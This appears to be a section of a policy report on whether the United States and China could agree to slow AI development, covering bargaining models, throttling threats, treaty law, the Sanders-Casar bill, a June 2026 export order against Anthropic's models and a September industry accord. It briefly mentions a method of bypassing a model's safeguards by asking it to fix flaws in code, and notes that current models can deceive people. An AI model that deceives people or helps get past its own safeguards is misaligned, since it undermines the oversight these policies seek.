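The compute gap that reassures Washington will worry Beijing, because a country with equal models and a seventh of the compute would still be behind if the agreement collapsed. China has taken a similar view of nuclear weapons. In 2020 its senior arms control official said that China would happily join talks with the United States and Russia if the Americans first cut their arsenal to China's level, knowing that they would not. Xi has since met Trump and Vladimir Putin for talks that touched on nuclear arms, according to the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026).

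The leader generally wants limits that preserve its advantage, and the follower wants to catch up before accepting any, but a deal can still be possible. Suppose the benefits of AI are worth 100, and in a race the United States has a 70% chance of winning them and China has a 30% chance. If racing also brings each country expected accident losses of 15, it is worth 55 to the United States and 15 to China. Both should then prefer any agreement that gives China between 15 and 45 and the United States the rest. If a freeze at present positions would give China 10 and full parity would give it 50, neither would be acceptable to both countries, but terms in between should be.

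But the odds will change after the two countries sign. Suppose they agree on 70 for the United States and 30 for China. If American companies' stock of chips or automated research later raised the US chance of winning a race to 90%, racing would be worth 75 to the United States, and it would want more than 70. If China's chip industry raised China's chance to 50%, racing would be worth 35 to China, and it would want more than 30. Each government can foresee this, and neither can bind its successors. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can prevent a deal even when both governments are honest about what they want today.

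Chinese officials have a historical reason to worry about accepting limits. In the Townhall column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American who had met party advisers and AI laboratory directors in China described raising the example of US-Soviet nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," his counterpart replied. The arms agreements did not cause the Soviet collapse, but they did not keep the weaker country from losing the wider competition.

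### Trading throttling for a slowdown

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib have proposed a way through. In 2025 they were hoping for something friendlier. Their *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) called collaboration the rational response to China's progress, and *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) proposed that both countries back a single laboratory, so that neither would come second. By October 2026, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, they had concluded that Washington also needed a threat. Their case runs roughly as follows:

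1. China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place.
2. The United States therefore has to offer a mutual deal, which China would prefer to continuing the race.
3. How attractive a deal looks to China depends on what will happen if it refuses.
4. The United States can make refusal worse by threatening to throttle China.
5. It should be ready to use that threat, and to give up throttling in return for a slowdown by both countries.

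The worked example shows why the threat and the offer should be combined. If throttling would cut China's chance of winning from 30% to 20%, racing becomes worth only 5 to China, and it would prefer even a freeze worth 10. But China would want to leave that freeze as soon as it stopped believing the threat, because racing without throttling is worth 15. It would want to stay in an agreement worth 25 even without the threat. The threat matters most if Beijing sees little danger in AI, because racing without throttling is then worth the full 30 to China, and it would reject anything less unless refusing meant being throttled.

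The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that a deal requires mutual self-interest but not mutual trust. This is a useful standard for judging an offer, and Amodei's combination of a negotiated slowdown with undiminished chip controls may not meet it. The reasoning behind that combination, as Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes it, is that the United States can risk slowing down only if China is slowed in parallel. To Beijing, that would look like a plan to keep China in second place.

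### Whether China would believe the threat

In the example, throttling makes racing worth 10 more to the United States. Washington would carry out the threat only if it stood to lose less than 10 from Chinese retaliation, and Beijing can do the same calculation. China dominates the supply of rare earths, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets, and of several other critical minerals. If the trade truce lapsed, China's export controls could return automatically and halt production of goods from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets, according to AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026). Tan (2026) calls the risk asymmetric in *America Didn’t Lose Its Rare Earth Industry. It Sold It*. A magnet is a small part of the price of a jet, so China gives up little revenue by withholding it, but without it the manufacturer may be unable to finish the jet.

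China's leverage has already restrained American policy. The two countries escalated their trade restrictions during 2025 and then rolled them back. By the end of the year, the Trump administration was declining to punish Chinese cyberespionage with new export controls or sanctions because it feared upsetting the truce (Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack*, 2026). Caro (2026), in *America’s freedom to slow A.I. is priced in magnets*, distinguishes between having a lead and being able to keep the policies that protect it.

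Beijing has kept up the threat of its own controls by suspending them only for short periods. On 9 November the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension of a ban on sales of dual-use goods to 16 American entities, but only for two months. The new expiry date, 10 January, is also the deadline for extending the wider truce, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

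But Washington imposed the November rule on rented compute three days before Trump met Xi. Rhodium Group calls it the biggest move on technology controls of Trump's second term. China had only threatened countermeasures by the time Xi greeted Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which broke with decades of precedent. This is only one episode, but it suggests that the United States can tighten controls on compute without immediately losing its supply of minerals.

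Throttling trade as a whole would be harder to believe. During the 2025 dispute, American farmers lost billions of dollars in soybean sales to China, according to reporting cited in ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, and broad restrictions would give Beijing every reason to use its minerals. A threat to withhold H200s would be weak for a different reason, which is that China has been turning them away. The threat with most force concerns the compute that Chinese companies still want, which they rent abroad or obtain through smugglers. Rhodium Group estimates how many times larger the installed American stock of compute would be in 2030 than the total available to Chinese companies:

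| US policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Lets Chinese companies rent compute through American cloud providers | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strictly enforces controls on rental and smuggling, and ends H200 licences | 17 times | 5 times |

Throttling would devastate China if its chipmakers disappoint, but if they succeed, it would leave China about where the milder policy would have left it with slow growth. Chinese leaders who believe in their own industry will discount the threat, and their confidence may grow as new factories open. The United States would therefore do better to bargain soon, while neither country knows how well those factories will work. Waiting should reduce US dependence on China for rare earths, but slowly. In *Can the US and its allies break China's grip on rare earths* (Seth, 2026), a senior American official says that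 reducing dependence on China would require a strategy for the whole supply chain.

Controls also give Washington leverage only if it is willing to lift them, and the administration has so far left chips out of its AI proposals to Beijing. Rented compute would be convenient to offer because an American cloud provider could monitor its use and cut it off if China broke the agreement, whereas chips are hard to take back once sold. But the ability to cut it off makes the offer less valuable to Beijing, which has been refusing American chips to avoid depending on them. Beijing would probably also want a lasting gain, such as a staggered slowdown that narrowed the gap on a fixed schedule. The two governments could exchange these concessions in small steps, each renewing its part every few months after inspectors had checked the previous step, so that neither would lose much if the other stopped.

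## Whether Washington could make and keep an agreement

Even if Beijing accepted limits, it would have to consider whether the United States could carry out its side. Trump could promise to slow American AI development, but he would need Congress to impose a lasting limit on American companies. A later president could still withdraw from the agreement.

### Legal routes

The Constitution lets the president make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present agree, so 34 senators can block one when all 100 vote. The president can instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by simple majority, although opponents in the Senate can usually force supporters to find 60 votes. Presidents can also act alone by making an executive agreement, which binds the country under international law, or a political commitment, which does not.

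| Route | Approval needed | Effect on private laboratories | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Usually none until Congress passes a law to carry it out | INF Treaty, 1987 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses | Binding if the same law sets limits for companies | SALT I, 1972 |
| Executive agreement | President alone | Only through powers the president already has | Paris Agreement, 2016 |
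| Political commitment | President alone | Only through powers the president already has | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 |

Senate approval alone would probably not make a training cap enforceable against OpenAI or Anthropic. Some treaties take effect directly in American courts, but Congress has to pass a law to create crimes or fund an agency. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors into private chemical plants, is a useful precedent. The Senate approved it in April 1997, and Congress took another 18 months to pass the law that applied it to American companies. Under that law, the government needs a warrant if a company refuses to admit inspectors, and the president may refuse an inspection that threatens national security. Congress would probably want the same exception for data centres. That exception could badly weaken an AI agreement, because the data centres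 most worth inspecting would also be the easiest to exempt on national security grounds.

How much new law an agreement needs depends on the limit. For an incident channel, Congress could simply require companies to report accidents to the government. For a ceiling on training runs, it would have to forbid runs above a certain size, give an agency power to inspect data centres, and set penalties. Limits on research would be the hardest to write, because publishing a scientific result is speech, and American courts rarely let the government forbid speech in advance. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights are speech too. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks the Supreme Court has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. A rule about how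 a company uses 32,000 chips should be easier to defend in court, since it regulates an industrial activity.

Trump can carry out what he and Xi have agreed so far without a new law. As commander-in-chief he can order the armed forces to keep humans in military decisions, but he has no comparable authority over a private laboratory. Even his power over the military is limited, because a 1961 law bars the executive branch from committing the country to significant cuts in its forces or weapons without a treaty or an act of Congress.

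The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, but its votes on nuclear arms have since become much closer. In 1999 it rejected the treaty banning all nuclear tests by 51 to 48, and in 2010 it approved New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, with only six votes to spare. A congressional-executive agreement therefore looks more practical than a treaty for AI, because it needs fewer senators' votes and a single law could both approve it and apply it to companies.

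### The record of leaving

The United States has left several important agreements, and each time the president decided without a vote in Congress. George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the country would leave the ABM Treaty, because he wanted to build missile defences that the treaty banned. Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. By then Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges. Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019 after Russia broke it.

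New START, by contrast, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. It had capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed a single extension of up to five years, which they used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation three years before the treaty expired, so both countries let it weaken.

The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30 years, whereas the Iran deal, which was not a treaty, lasted less than three. That is too few cases to prove much, but a president who has to win over two-thirds of the Senate probably ends up with an agreement that Republicans and Democrats can both accept. Any protection this gives is political, since no court has ever made a president get consent before leaving a treaty. In 2023 Congress tried to add legal protection for NATO by forbidding the president to leave the alliance without the support of two-thirds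 of the Senate or an act of Congress. It could put the same clause in a law on AI, though nobody has tested it in court.

The ABM Treaty is probably the most worrying of these precedents for Beijing. Bush withdrew because the treaty kept the United States from building a technology it wanted, and a limit on AI would put every future president in the same position.

This makes an American promise less valuable, but not worthless. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that racing is worth 15 to China and an agreement is worth 25 if both countries keep it. Suppose also that China gets only 5 if the United States leaves early. China should then sign if it puts the chance of an early American exit below 50%. If China received more of its benefits at the start, and an early exit left it with 12, it could accept a chance of up to 77%. An unreliable United States will therefore have to provide more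 of China's benefits early, which is another reason to exchange concessions in small steps.

The freedom to leave also has an advantage, because senators who expect China to cheat are more likely to approve an agreement that the United States can leave quickly.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

The most ambitious proposal in Congress would limit American companies first and seek agreements abroad afterwards. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. It has five main parts:

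- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence
- a pause in the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules
- a Department of Artificial Intelligence, to which companies would submit plans before developing an advanced system and which would have to approve it before release
- up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban or the pause, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies
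- a national policy of seeking international agreements, and using tools such as export controls, to prevent superintelligence everywhere

The ban may cover much more than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts as superintelligence any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale do so. News reports on the later version mention only systems that exceed human abilities, a harder test to meet. But Roll Call reported that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people, which today's models already have. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this problem by setting its limits in FLOP.

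*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI wants a deal with China, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

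Some people, including some in the industry, object that the United States should not impose a pause at home until there is an international one. Casar replied that no other industry is left to voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it does not address China. A new department could easily need more than a year to write its rules, and Chinese companies are only months behind. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) adds that restricting an American model brings no security if foreign or open-weight models can do the same things, because users would move to models that American officials cannot monitor or switch off.

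Congress could meet most of this objection by passing the limits now and having them take effect only when China has accepted equivalent ones and inspectors are in place. American companies would give up nothing in the meantime, and Chinese negotiators would know that Washington could keep its side. The sponsors' summary contains no such condition. Some rules, though, need not wait for China. Requiring companies to isolate dangerous tests would reduce the American lead only slightly, and it might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

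### Money and public opinion

Investors have staked a lot of money on continued AI progress. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share-sale prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A ten-year halt could wipe out much of these valuations, though a slowdown of a few months might do them little harm.

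The industry has already weakened a far milder measure, Trump's order asking companies to share advanced models with the government before release. According to an article in the legal publication Lawfare, he cancelled the signing ceremony in May 2026, hours before it was due to start, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. The version he signed 12 days later cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30. Companies would presumably fight a binding cap harder than they fought voluntary testing.

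The AI industry would be divided over an agreement. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. The heads of several laboratories have also called for a slowdown, which makes it harder for lobbyists to dismiss the idea as hostile to the industry.

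Polls suggest that the public is more cautious than Washington. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules and 9% chose speed. That autumn the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults about superhuman AI, and 64% thought that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for such limits, so its result deserves more caution than Gallup's.

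Both polls predate the events of summer 2026, and neither shows how many people would still want limits if they thought China might cheat. A more recent AP-NORC poll found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. That concern might help a campaign against data centres, but it doesn't necessarily mean support for a treaty on superintelligence.

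### What the June restrictions show

Ten days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, his administration showed how much force it could use without Congress. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

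Anthropic said the method of bypassing Fable's safeguards that worried officials amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company argued that other public models could find the same flaws, but it complied anyway. DW reported that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and deal with them.

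OpenAI seems to have learned from this. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and it did not get approval for a broad launch until July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now decides when companies may release their best models, even though Trump's June order disclaimed mandatory licensing. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

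The legal basis for all this is weak. The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that officials often send such letters to chip companies, but had never sent one so broad. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the authority plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which appeared after Bloomberg had published the letter, is more doubtful:

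- The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted every foreigner.
- Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export. But someone who asks Fable a question receives only an answer and never sees the model's weights or code.
- The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

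The department could answer that access to a model amounts to a transfer, because foreign laboratories can copy the model by distillation. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so judges may never settle the question. Judges may also be growing less willing to read broad new powers into old laws. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in 2026, and another Lawfare article argues that courts could apply Justice Gorsuch's reasoning in that case to civilian export controls.

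Even if the order was lawful, export controls would be a poor way to enforce a limit agreement. They govern what companies send to foreigners. If American employees train a model in Texas for the company's own use, they export nothing, however large the model is. Officials could make training harder by denying a laboratory's foreign researchers access, but that would hardly be a cap. The June order also didn't hold back Anthropic's development for long, since the company was selling a successor, Fable 5.1, by the beginning of September.

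### The September accord

Three months later, Trump asked the companies to restrain themselves. The result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta) signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the process.

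The accord covers more of the danger than the June order did, because it applies to training as well as to finished products, and to six companies instead of one. But it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. The accord also doesn't limit how large a model a company may train or how fast it may proceed. Amodei called it only "a start", and under the text its measures could later become law.

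The two episodes suggest that the government could enforce limits at home, but would need a new law to do so dependably. It stopped the sale of two leading models within hours, and the company did not resist. Frontier training takes place at a small number of companies in very large buildings, where American officials, unlike inspectors abroad, could use warrants and subpoenas. The government lacks both a legal power over training and a president who wants to use it. Without that power, a determined president could probably delay releases for weeks or months through pressure, but could not count on being able to limit training for years.

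A law would also make American restraint easier for others to believe. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the White House met the leading companies in August about its voluntary framework for testing new models. The White House had still not published the framework in October. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. China cannot check whether American companies are following rules it has never seen, and a ban on sharing models might prevent the joint testing that an agreement could require.

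Several critics of the June order want Congress to replace such improvisation. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls for a standard way to assess models, with remedies proportionate to the problem. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. These proposals mostly concern model releases. For the government to carry out an agreement on limits, Congress would have to extend the same powers to training.
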